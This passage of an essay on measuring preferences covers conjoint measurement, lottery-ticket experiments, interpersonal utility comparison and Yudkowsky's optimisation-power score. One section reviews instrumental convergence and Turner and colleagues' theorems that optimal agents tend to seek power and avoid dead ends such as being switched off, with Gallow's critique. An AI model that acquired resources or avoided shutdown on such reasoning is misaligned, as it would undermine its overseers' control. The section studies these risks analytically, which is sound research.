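One reader of Wentworth's essay took a measuring stick to be a resource that the agent trades in proportion to utility, and worried that people get diminishing returns from almost every resource. Another replied that proportionality was unnecessary, because we can convert each payment into utility if we know how the agent's utility grows with the resource. This conversion works for the diner. Her first payment lowered her utility by $\ln 100 - \ln 50 = \ln 2$ and her second by $\ln 50 - \ln 25 = \ln 2$. But to calculate this, the observer has to know the logarithm, which is her cardinal utility for money,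 and he began without knowing any of her utilities. Guessing that her utility was quasilinear, with $v(B)=50$ and $v(C)=75$, would have explained the same three payments equally well.

### Measuring pizza and money together

The observer can escape this circle by measuring both things at once. This method is called additive conjoint measurement, and *Unique finite conjoint measurement* credits it to Gérard Debreu (1960) and to Duncan Luce and John Tukey (1964). The observer only has to know how the diner ranks combinations of pizza and money, and doesn't need a way to join two pizzas or even to add two sums of money.

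The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, whose temperature and pressure together determine its volume. Luce and Tukey showed how to build additive scales for temperature and pressure from comparisons between volumes, without needing a way to measure volume. In the diner's case, pizza and money replace temperature and pressure, and her preferences between combinations of them replace the comparisons between volumes.

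The drop from one sum of money to another, say from $100 to $50, can serve as a measuring rod. If an agent is indifferent between A with $100 and B with $50, the upgrade from A to B exactly makes up for the drop. If she is also indifferent between B with $100 and C with $50, the upgrade from B to C makes up for the same drop. The two upgrades must then be equal in utility, so A, B and C form a standard sequence.

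The observer can then use the upgrade from A to B to measure what money is worth to her. The upgrade makes up for a drop from $100 to $50, from $50 to $25, or from $25 to $12.50. These drops therefore reduce her utility equally, though the dollar amounts are very different. The observer has found points on the logarithmic curve without assuming it, and he could find more by using other pizzas between A and B.

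The method works only if some pair of scales fits her preferences in the form $v(x) + f(m)$. This is the full version of separability, and it asks more than that the order of the pizzas stay the same at every level of wealth. Suppose that the upgrade from A to B makes up for a drop from $50 to $25, and the upgrade from B to C for a drop from $100 to $50. If the form fits, then

$$v(B)-v(A) = f(50)-f(25), \qquad v(C)-v(B) = f(100)-f(50),$$

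and adding the two equations gives $v(C)-v(A) = f(100)-f(25)$. So the upgrade from A to C must make up for the whole drop from $100 to $25, as it does for this diner. Transitivity alone doesn't guarantee it, because the first two facts have no combination of pizza and money in common and so cannot form a chain. Measurement theorists call the general version of this requirement double cancellation. The remaining conditions resemble those on rods. Some sum of money must match each upgrade, and enough equal steps must cover any gap.

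The two scales then share a unit, but each has its own zero. With only a few pizzas and a few possible sums, more than one set of gaps may fit the same preferences. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of options is enough to determine the gaps.

A resource can rank an agent's options if more of it is always better and the amount the agent has doesn't change the order of the options. A cardinal scale also requires full separability, but the resource's value can then follow almost any rising curve. In the dispute over Wentworth's essay, one reader therefore asked for too much by wanting a resource proportional to utility, while another accepted a resource of which more is never worse, which is too weak a condition even for ranking. Wentworth needed only a ranking for his pizza example, where a topping's utility was its position in the order. Constant marginal value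 is convenient because it lets the observer read the utility gaps directly from prices, without constructing the scale.

Two diners can pay the same price for every swap and still choose differently between gambles. Consider a second diner whose utility for having $m$ dollars is $m$ with pizza A, $2m$ with B and $4m$ with C. The logarithm of her utility is the first diner's utility, so both women rank every combination of pizza and money in the same order and pay the same price for every swap. But with $100 in hand, the second diner's utilities for the three pizzas are 100, 200 and 400, so B is a third of the way from A to C for her, whereas it is halfway for the first diner. If each could have either B for certain or a gamble between A and C, the first would need a one-in-two chance of C to find the gamble as good as B, and the second would need only a one-in-three chance.

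We can't tell these two apart from any exchange of pizza for money. Quasilinear prices have the same limitation, since an agent who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by $v(x)+m$ may still be cautious about gambles. Conjoint measurement gives the utility differences needed for expected utility, but only if the additive form also describes the agent's preferences between lotteries.

### Probability as a measuring stick

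Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard gamble avoids this problem by using probabilities instead of dollars. The traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff measured Bangkok's utility as a probability. The method can also measure outcomes outside the range of the two that fix the scale. If $u(a)=0$, $u(b)=1$ and the agent prefers $c$ to both, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the gamble between $c$ and $a$ that is as good as $b$. If that gamble gives $c$ with probability $x$, then $x\,u(c) = 1$, so $u(c) = 1/x$. For example, if the chance of $c$ is one half, its utility is 2.

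The method fails for some agents. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes one who ranks $c$ between $a$ and $b$ but prefers $c$ to every gamble between them, which violates the continuity axiom. The method also requires the agent to believe the stated odds, because the calculation treats them as her degrees of belief.

Chances can also serve as a currency. Suppose the first diner has $100 and holds some of 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives her a one per cent chance of a single prize of $1,500. If her tickets amount to a probability $p$, her expected utility is

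$$v(x) + (1-p)\ln 100 + p\ln 1600 = v(x) + \ln 100 + p\,\ln 16.$$

This is quasilinear in $p$. Her utility for money is as curved as before, but her money can now take only two values, and her expected utility is linear in the probability of each. Since $\ln 2$ is a quarter of $\ln 16$, she will pay 25 tickets for the upgrade from A to B and another 25 for the upgrade from B to C, in any order and from any holding large enough to cover the price. When she paid in dollars, the same upgrades cost her $50 and $25.

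Tickets must still be separable from what they measure, so their value can't depend on which pizza the diner has. The second diner violates this condition because she values the prize more when she has a better pizza. If she began with 80 tickets, she would give up about 43 for B and then about 22 for C, even though the upgrade to C is worth twice as much to her as the upgrade to B at any fixed number of tickets. A standard gamble between the pizzas themselves, with her money held at $100, avoids this problem because it needs no separate prize. She can also hold at most 100 tickets, so tickets can't measure an upgrade worth more than the prize.

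### Do people treat lottery tickets as utility?

Cedric Smith proposed paying people in lottery tickets in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first used the method in an experiment in 1979. They wanted to test bargaining theories whose predictions depend on the bargainers' utilities, which experimenters normally don't know. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the design. Two players negotiated how to divide a set of tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning her own cash prize. If the players failed to agree, neither got anything. If we set the utility of the prize at 1 and of nothing at 0, then 40 per cent of the tickets has a utility of 0.4, whatever the size of the prize and however the player feels about risk.

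According to the classical theories, knowing each other's prizes should not have changed how the players divided the tickets, because the utilities available to them were the same either way. When each player knew only her own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. But when both players knew both prizes, and the prizes differed in size, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more of the tickets, which brought their expected winnings closer together. Roth and Schoumaker suspected that the information had changed what each player expected the other to accept. Another possibility is that the tickets failed to measure utility. If a player dislikes winning less than her opponent, she cares about more than two outcomes, so 40 per cent of the tickets need not be worth 0.4 to her.

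Later experiments tested whether people paid in lottery tickets behave as expected-utility theory predicts. An expected-utility maximiser should be risk neutral in tickets, meaning that she always picks the option with the highest expected number of them, however widely the number might vary. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995, published in a journal in 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in tickets and another directly in money. Both groups chose between lotteries and put values on them. The ticket group departed significantly further from risk neutrality than the money group. The difference grew when participants had easy access to each option's expected value and a measure of its spread, so difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

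Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout reached the opposite conclusion in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013). In a simple experiment, they found that people were generally risk-averse when the prizes were money, and that offering lottery tickets instead moved them significantly closer to risk neutrality.

Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, then tried the method on 119 people at Heidelberg. Each token gave a one per cent chance of winning €5, and one of their two tasks was to choose among four gambles on a coin toss:

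| Tokens if heads | Tokens if tails | Expected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 52 | 28 | 40 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 |
| 84 | 0 | 42 |

A participant who takes the sure 38 tokens has a 38 per cent chance of winning €5. One who takes the third gamble has a 44 per cent chance, once we combine the coin toss with the final draw. Both options end in €5 or nothing, so the certainty of getting 38 tokens doesn't benefit her. Only 34 per cent of participants chose the third gamble, and 58 per cent chose one of the two above it. In the other task, a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, 17 per cent of those with usable answers behaved as if they were risk neutral. Only 11 of 110 people behaved this way in both tasks.

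These results closely resembled those of earlier studies in the same laboratory that had paid money for similar tasks, so Oechssler and Sofianos concluded that tickets neither helped nor hurt. The stakes were small, since taking the sure 38 tokens cost a participant an average of 30 cents. Even so, the method needs only two assumptions, that people want a higher chance of the larger prize and that they care only about the final odds. Probably few participants wanted a lower chance of winning €5, so the second assumption is more likely to have failed.

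Oechssler and Sofianos also cite an experiment in which most people did behave as if they were risk neutral. The experimenters paid the average result of many draws from the chosen gamble, which removes most of the spread. This result would make sense if people dislike spread in whatever unit they receive and treat tickets as a good in their own right. An extra ticket would then be worth less to them the more tickets they already had, and they would give up different numbers of tickets for equal upgrades, just as they do with dollars.

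## What more is needed to compare different agents?

Wentworth suggested negentropy as a universally useful resource, but "universal" can mean three things: that every agent wants the resource, that an observer can express every agent's trade-offs in it, as Wentworth did with one diner's pizzas and dollars, or that equal amounts of it mean equal amounts of utility for different agents. A resource that is universal in the first two senses may still not show whose gain is larger.

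Suppose Ann and Ben both have quasilinear utility, and each dollar adds 1 to either person's utility. Ann will pay up to $30 for a better seat at the theatre, and Ben up to $20. Multiplying Ben's utility by 1,000, like any positive affine transformation, leaves his choices unchanged, so he will still pay up to $20. But a dollar now adds 1,000 to his utility, and the seat adds 20,000, compared with 30 for Ann. An observer can't determine from their choices which of Ben's two scales to compare with Ann's.

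### Does every agent want resources?

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and his list of these means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π and one whose goal is to paint a logo on the Moon could both use energy and raw materials.

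Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the POWER of a state $s$ as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an agent with that reward function could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

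Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect, $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count, and subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for starting in $s$. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two draws.

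A simple example shows why most goals favour the state with more options. An agent can take a left door to room A or a right door to a hall, from which it can enter room B or room C. It can't go back, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms. Room A gets the 3 in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four, so the right door is better for four of the six reward functions. The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function favours the left door, swapping the rewards of A and B produces one that favours the right door, so the right door is better for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the left.

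The swap works because the places beyond the right door include a copy of what lies beyond the left. All of Turner and colleagues' results require this kind of symmetry. One consequence is that most reward functions favour avoiding a dead end, such as being switched off, if the agent could otherwise reach several places where it could stay. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share of rearrangements from a half to three quarters for one small world with a dead end.

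These theorems are about options, not amounts of a resource that an agent could spend. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally and sees the whole state, and they count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though they acknowledge that designers do not pick rewards at random. The theorems also describe only most agents, and an agent in the minority would spend nothing on access to the right door, however much that access is worth on average.

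In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to collect resources.

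Gallow then asks what an agent would probably do if its desires were random. He gives every possible world a value drawn independently, each from a distribution symmetric about the same mean. For any two acts, the agent is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. If there are $n$ acts and the agent can care about which one it performs, each act has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being the best, which is 25 per cent for three acts. He finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that lead to further choices and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

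The bias towards further choices has the same source as the preference for the right door. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of many later prizes, it will probably wait, since today's prize would have to beat all the others. But Gallow shows that this needn't make the agent cautious. Suppose it can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the agent sticks to its plans and its desires are drawn at random from a normal distribution, it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

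One critic replied that Gallow had compared whole plans, when the question was what the best plans have in common. Almost all of the best plans might begin with "improve technology" even if any two plans were equally likely to be the better one. The logic seems right, but it applies only if improving technology makes many plans possible. Gallow thought his critics should object to how he spread probabilities over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead.

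A resource can measure an agent's preferences as long as the agent prefers having more of it, which is a weaker condition than either side is arguing about. The diner can reveal her preferences with money she already has, even if she would never go out of her way to earn more. Gallow grants that agents plausibly prefer having more of some of the items on Bostrom's list. But if a tonne of steel would not help the milk-fetching agent deliver the milk any sooner, the agent is indifferent to having it, so steel cannot measure its preferences.

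### Resources in a rival's hands

A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that an agent's utility rises only with the resources it controls. In an enemy's hands, the same resources make it worse off. This affects measurement as well as motive, because a payment has to go somewhere. Suppose that each dollar Ann holds adds 1 to her utility and each dollar her rival holds subtracts $k$. If an upgrade adds $\Delta v$ to her utility, the most she will pay her rival for it is the $p$ that satisfies

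$$\Delta v - p - kp = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\Delta v}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 1/2$, she would pay a stranger $30 for an upgrade worth 30 to her, but would pay her rival only $20. An observer who ignored the recipient would think she valued the two upgrades differently.

The reader suggested defining control through "optimisation at a distance", Wentworth's idea that an optimiser steers parts of the world far away from itself. Wentworth agreed and said his next essay would argue that this idea leads to a natural solution to the whole measuring-stick problem. But if a resource counts only when some agent controls it, Wentworth's program has to find the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world before it can look for resources.

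### When utility can change hands

If Ann and Ben both have quasilinear utility, a payment of $10 from Ann to Ben lowers her utility by 10 and raises his by 10. Whatever else they decide, they can use payments to divide their total utility in any way their money allows. Game theorists call this transferable utility. A review of *When do market games have transferable utility?* (1985) explains that several well-known solutions in game theory originally applied only to games with transferable utility. Economists were less comfortable with the assumption, because most well-behaved economies do not satisfy it.

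Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the exact condition for people who trade goods in a market. Let $V_i(p, m_i)$ be the highest utility that person $i$ can reach with income $m_i$ at prices $p$. Given some regularity conditions, utility is transferable if and only if we can write everyone's $V_i$ in what economists call the Gorman polar form:

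$$V_i(p, m_i) = \alpha(p)\,m_i + \beta_i(p).$$

The term $\beta_i$ can differ from person to person, but $\alpha$ has to be the same for everyone. An extra dollar then adds $\alpha(p)$ to anyone's utility, rich or poor, so moving a dollar from one person to another leaves total utility unchanged. The condition also requires that, at given prices, everyone divide an extra dollar among the goods in the same way, which rich and poor households probably don't do.

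Equal amounts of money now mean equal amounts of utility, but this is because we chose the scales to make them match. The condition requires only that we *can* write people's utilities in this form. If we multiply Ben's utility by 1,000, his purchases stay the same and his $\alpha$ becomes 1,000 times Ann's, so we can't use market behavior to determine which scale is correct.

A common price doesn't settle the matter either. If Ann and Ben both buy bread at price $p$, and each buys some but could have bought a little more or less, then

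$$\text{utility of a little more bread to person } i = \lambda_i\, p,$$

per unit of bread, where $\lambda_i$ is what an extra dollar is worth to that person. The price is the same for both, but $\lambda_i$ need not be. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Ann and Ben share a utility scale, that each has utility $v(x) + \ln m$, and that some medical treatment adds $\ln 2$ to the utility of either. Ann has $100 and will pay at most $50. Ben has $10,000 and will pay at most $5,000. The treatment does them equal good, and an auction would give it to Ben.

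Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, makes the same complaint about proposals for public decisions in which citizens bid money for the policies they prefer and the bids are treated as strengths of preference. A wealthy minority could then outbid everyone else. A bid measures willingness to pay, and we can convert it into welfare only if we already know how to compare utility between people.

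### Robbins, Harsanyi and the missing fact

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that economists should not compare one person's utility with another's. They could still recommend a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but choosing between changes with both winners and losers would be a matter for politics. Pivato thinks this gives up too much. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe, and Juan and his are in a concentration camp, few people would doubt that Zara is better off. Even crude comparisons like this can decide some real questions, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief.

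The economist John Harsanyi defended comparisons of utility between people in the 1950s. One proposal associated with him is that we compare utilities by empathy, imagining ourselves in another person's place. But *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* (Browning and Veit, 2021) notes that two people who try this may get different answers.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses. Suppose that each person maximises expected utility, that society's preferences do so too, and that society agrees whenever the individuals do. Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

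$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

Harsanyi's result is strong, but his conditions do not determine the weights. If we multiply Ben's utility by 1,000 and divide his weight by 1,000, $W$ stays the same. The comparison between Ann and Ben therefore depends on how we choose the weights.

A separate dispute is whether there is any fact for the weights to match. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, compares the problem with W. V. Quine's argument that rival translations of a language can fit everything its speakers say. List concludes that even the strongest evidence he considers leaves comparisons of utility underdetermined, but that they are indeterminate only if we also deny that there is a truth beyond the evidence. He thinks we could settle them without being arbitrary either by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable,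 or by giving moral significance to certain states of affairs.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, whose 2020 book Browning and Veit review, go further and hold that there is no such truth, only conventions that people mistake for it. Browning and Veit disagree, because people's similar brains and shared evolutionary history might ground real facts about how one person's pleasure compares with another's. Coakley, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, also treats the problem as one of limited knowledge. These replies are plausible for pleasure, which a scan might one day measure. They don't carry over easily to a utility function that only summarises an agent's choices, since Ben's choices fit both of his scales equally well.

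Narens and Skyrms also describe how to avoid the question by multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. If we make Ben's utility 1,000 times larger, the product for every option becomes 1,000 times larger, so the order of the options stays the same. But multiplication needs a meaningful zero for each person, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern method doesn't provide. Multiplication also fails when an option brings pleasure to some people and pain to others.

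### Two rules for equal weight

A simpler response is to rescale everybody's utilities by some rule that treats people alike. Range normalisation makes the distance between each person's best and worst options equal to 1. Variance normalisation makes the variance equal instead, which we can do by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their mean. Suppose that Ann and Ben have to agree on a use for an empty plot of land:

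| Option | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 18 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.57 |
| Library | 2 | 10 | 1.11 | 2.29 |
| Pool | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Car park | 8 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.14 |

Ann's utilities have a range of 18 and Ben's have a range of 10. If we scale them to have equal ranges, the library's total is $2/18 + 10/10 = 1.11$, which is higher than the park's total of $18/18 = 1$. Ann's utilities have a mean of 7, and the squared distances from that mean are 121, 25, 49 and 1, which average 49, so her standard deviation is 7. Ben's standard deviation is 5. If we instead scale the utilities to have equal variances, the park's total is $18/7 = 2.57$, which is higher than the library's total of $2/7 + 10/5 = 2.29$.

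Multiplying Ben's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change the result under either rule, nor should it. If we added the raw utilities instead, the park would win by 18 to 12 before the multiplication, and the library would win by 10,002 to 18 after it. The two rules disagree because Ben's utilities are at the two ends of his range, which gives him the largest standard deviation that a range of 10 allows. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore shrinks Ben's more than Ann's.

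In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that range normalisation is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. At the top of a person's ranking there is nothing left to satisfy, and at the bottom nothing is satisfied. Suppose Jill's preferences became identical to Ira's while her welfare stayed the same. If we had placed the tops of their rankings at different levels, Hausman says, we would have to conclude both that her welfare had changed and that it hadn't.

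The economist Amartya Sen had already objected in 1970 that other rules looked just as fair. For example, we could set everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, which gives the park 0.64 and the library 0.57. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively prefers equal variances, arguing that this rule best captures the idea of giving everyone an equal say, and derives it from axioms in two ways. But range normalisation can also be derived from axioms, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) offers a new set that it describes as more straightforward than earlier ones. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill on rules of this kind wrote that the search for one had in a sense failed. He added that no reasonable rule is immune to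 people lying about their preferences.

The rules also depend on which options we include. If we add a rubbish tip to the list, with a utility of 0 for Ann and −10 for Ben, Ben's range doubles to 20, so his preference for the library over the park counts half as much. Under the rule that equalises ranges, the park now beats the library by 1.5 to 1.11, though neither of them wanted the tip. According to *Statistical normalization methods*, any rule that rescales utilities afresh for each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, so a committee following one would be open to a money pump. The paper therefore rescales once, over all the sets of options that might arise, but then people have to agree on which sets those are and how likely each is. Hausman likewise used a person's full ranking of everything they had conceived of.

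Range normalisation has a further problem when people care about others. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) shows that if Ann has preferences about how Ben and a third person fare, rescaling her utility makes society's comparison between those two depend on how much she cares about other people.

Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber proposed rescaling people's utilities so that a little extra money is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes it. This equality holds by definition, and the case for the rule is ethical. Away from the poverty line, a dollar can still be worth more to one person than to another. We could rescale utilities using negentropy in the same way, by choosing a level at which one more bit counts equally for every agent, but measuring the bits wouldn't determine which level to choose. Yudkowsky's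 optimisation power doesn't require this choice, because it depends only on how an agent ranks outcomes and so stays the same when we multiply Ben's utility by 1,000.

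## Can bits of optimisation measure what an agent achieves?

Optimisation power is a score, in bits, for how high an outcome stands in an agent's ranking. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We count the possible outcomes, count those that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as preferred as } x}.$$

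Suppose an agent prefers the marble to be in a higher-numbered slot, and gets it into slot 15 of 16. Two slots, 15 and 16, are at least that good, so the score is $\log_2(16/2) = 3$ bits. Slot 16 would score 4 bits and slot 1 would score 0.

Counting the slots treats them all as equally likely. The general version replaces the count with a baseline distribution $p$, the distribution of outcomes that we assume would hold without the optimiser:

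$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)}.$$

The sum covers every outcome $y$ that the agent likes at least as much as $x$, so it is the chance of doing at least this well without the agent. If a room left alone has a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy by evening, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

Yudkowsky also called this score negentropy relative to a preference ordering, but it differs from physical negentropy. Confining the marble to the bottom four slots gives the same negentropy as confining it to the top four, but the average optimisation power is about 0.15 bits for the bottom four and 2.85 bits for the top four. His example was a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position means moving a bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Nobody's preferences depend on that photon, so the world can move up somebody's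 ranking without breaking the second law of thermodynamics.

### A shared unit

Because the score depends only on a ranking, the scores of agents with unrelated goals share a unit, which measures improbability. Suppose the four possible uses of Ann and Ben's plot of land are equally likely. Ann scores 2 bits if she gets the park, her favourite. Ben likes the library and the pool equally, and better than the rest, so he can score at most $\log_2(4/2) = 1$ bit. He would score half as much as Ann even if both of them got exactly what they wanted.

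Scores for independent tasks sometimes add up. An agent that gets the best of 4 equally likely results in one task and the best of 8 in another scores 2 bits and 3 bits. The pair is the best of 32, so it scores 5 bits. But the scores can fail to add up if the agent would trade success in one task for success in the other. Suppose two tasks each have four equally likely results, worth 1 to 4 points, and the agent wants the highest total. A result of 3 points scores 1 bit in either task. Of the 16 possible pairs, 6 have a total of at least 6 points, so getting 3 points in both tasks scores $\log_2(16/6)$, or about 1.4 bits, instead of 2.

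Even where scores add, the total can look odd. A hundred independent wins by the chess computer Deep Blue would score a hundred times as much as one win. Yudkowsky remarked that its programmers did their optimising once, whereas the machine had to optimise in every game. He concluded that how impressive a feat seems to people is a separate and more complicated quantity.

### Changing the score without changing the result

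Adding 16 slots that the agent likes less than the existing ones makes slot 15 the second best of 32 and raises its score from 3 bits to 4. A critic gave the example of an agent that has to print a whole number, wants it to be as small as possible, and prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, printing 0 scores about 33 bits, and if it can handle twenty, about 66 bits. The larger printer adds more ways to do badly without making the task harder.

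The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Moving the marble from slot 14 to slot 15 raises the score from about 2.4 bits to 3, whether the agent's utility goes from 2 to 3 or from 2 to 1,000. The baseline alone sets the size of each step. With equally likely slots, the step from slot 1 to slot 2 adds 0.09 bits and the step from 15 to 16 adds 1 bit, even if the agent cares most about getting out of slot 1.

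Bits of optimisation don't measure effort either. Pressing a button that brings about an agent's favourite possible world scores far more than pressing the button beside it that produces a taco, although both take the same effort. Similarly, a foolish king will usually outscore a brilliant peasant. These results are correct if we want to know how far the world has moved in an agent's favour, but they make the score a poor guide to the agent's ability.

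### The world without the optimiser

In 2012 Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation and agents, tried to turn Yudkowsky's description into mathematics, but couldn't say what the world would be like "in the absence of" an optimiser. The phrase could mean that the matter making up the optimiser is gone, or that it is still there but doing nothing. The question is even harder for evolution or a forest fire, because neither has a clear boundary.

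One reader suggested using a baseline in which random noise replaces the optimiser's output. This has the advantage of separating skill from freedom, since a prisoner would be compared only with what somebody else could do in the same cell. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car will hit things if its controls receive random signals, but will stay where it is if they receive none. A driver who leaves the car parked all day scores well against the random baseline and achieves nothing against a baseline of no output.

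*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) builds the baseline from a reference agent, such as one that always does nothing. We run this agent in the same environment and see how likely each state is at each moment. The method gives definite numbers, but we have to choose the reference agent and know where the original agent ends and its environment begins.

Another critic made a similar point using the example of a friend driving you to an airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, but not which turns your friend will take. In the natural baseline, the friend turns at random. To get that baseline, we have to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport but remember everything else about the city. A program would need a way to detect agents before it could do this, which is awkward for Wentworth because he wanted a measuring stick that could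 help to find them.

Some people also objected that a baseline made of probabilities belongs to the observer and not to the world. Somebody who knew everything about the robot would not be surprised to find the room tidy, so the robot's optimisation power would seem to vanish. The reply was that the 11 bits came from beliefs about the room without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot, so greater confidence that the room would have stayed untidy raises the robot's score. An experimenter could check these beliefs by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only one. The reply seems right for robots and rooms, though nobody can run the experiment for evolution.

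Yudkowsky also read the score as the surprise an observer should feel if no optimiser were at work, and so as evidence that one was. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this repeats a familiar mistake about statistical tests. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

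### Putting utilities back in

If an agent gets the second best of three outcomes, we would probably give it more credit when that outcome is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Several people have tried to build a score that reflects this difference. This is difficult because a utility function has no fixed unit or zero, so the score must not depend on the choice of either.

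Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that, if we know an agent's utility function, we could score its plan instead of its outcome. The score would depend on the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. A plan's expected utility reflects how much better some outcomes are than others, but the score uses only the plans' ranking by expected utility. It also requires a baseline distribution over plans.

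Altair imagined the distribution over futures changing from moment to moment. He wanted the score to be positive exactly when expected utility was rising, and wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought optimisers naturally improve themselves and get increasing returns. He tentatively proposed dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its size. For a single action $a$, compared with a baseline $p$, the corresponding score is

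$$\frac{E_a(u) - E_p(u)}{|E_p(u)|},$$

where $E_a(u)$ is the expected utility if the agent acts and $E_p(u)$ the expected utility under the baseline. Consider four equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 2, 4 and 10, which average 4. An agent that makes sure of the best one scores $(10-4)/4 = 1.5$. If we add 6 to every utility, its preferences are the same but the score falls to $(16-10)/10 = 0.6$. Altair himself disliked the absolute value, and the way the score blows up when the baseline's expected utility is zero.

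A reader of his proposal suggested dividing instead by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. If the agent could have chosen any of the four outcomes, its score is about 1.6, and adding 6 to every utility doesn't change it. This is the variance normalisation that voting theorists use, so it shares the weakness that the score depends on which options we list.

In 2023 two researchers set out to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon had done for information, which was to turn a vague idea into a quantity with a standard unit. Their first attempt measured every utility from the worst outcome, $w$, and asked what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

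$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y\succeq x} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}.$$

In the example with utilities of 0, 2, 4 and 10, the best outcome contributes 10 of the total of 16, so achieving it scores $\log_2(16/10)$, or 0.68 bits. Adding a fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.99 bits, because utilities are now measured from −1,000 and the best outcome's share becomes $1010/4016$.

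Inventing a catastrophe far worse than the real outcomes makes those outcomes look almost equally good, so the score approaches Yudkowsky's, which is 2 bits here. The proposers rejected their measure because of this sensitivity, but they mistakenly thought the catastrophe could push the score as low as we like. The measure also fails when there are three outcomes. The worst contributes nothing to the total, so the second best always scores 0, however good it is.

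Wentworth's coding-length measure, another way of writing expected utility in bits, inherits the arbitrary unit of the utility function.

### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who also works on the theory of agents, suggested starting from how much an action disturbs the world, whatever anybody wants. An agent then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score for an action that raises expected utility is

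$$\min_{q\,:\;E_q(u)\,\ge\,E_a(u)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The minimum is taken over every distribution $q$ with at least the expected utility that the agent achieved. If the robot tidies the room and also shuffles a pack of cards that nobody cares about, the shuffling adds nothing to its score, because some $q$ has the room tidy and the cards undisturbed. When an action lowers expected utility, the score is minus the smallest divergence between the distribution the agent brought about and one as good as the baseline.

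Suppose the room has a 1/4 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot raises this to 1/2, the score is

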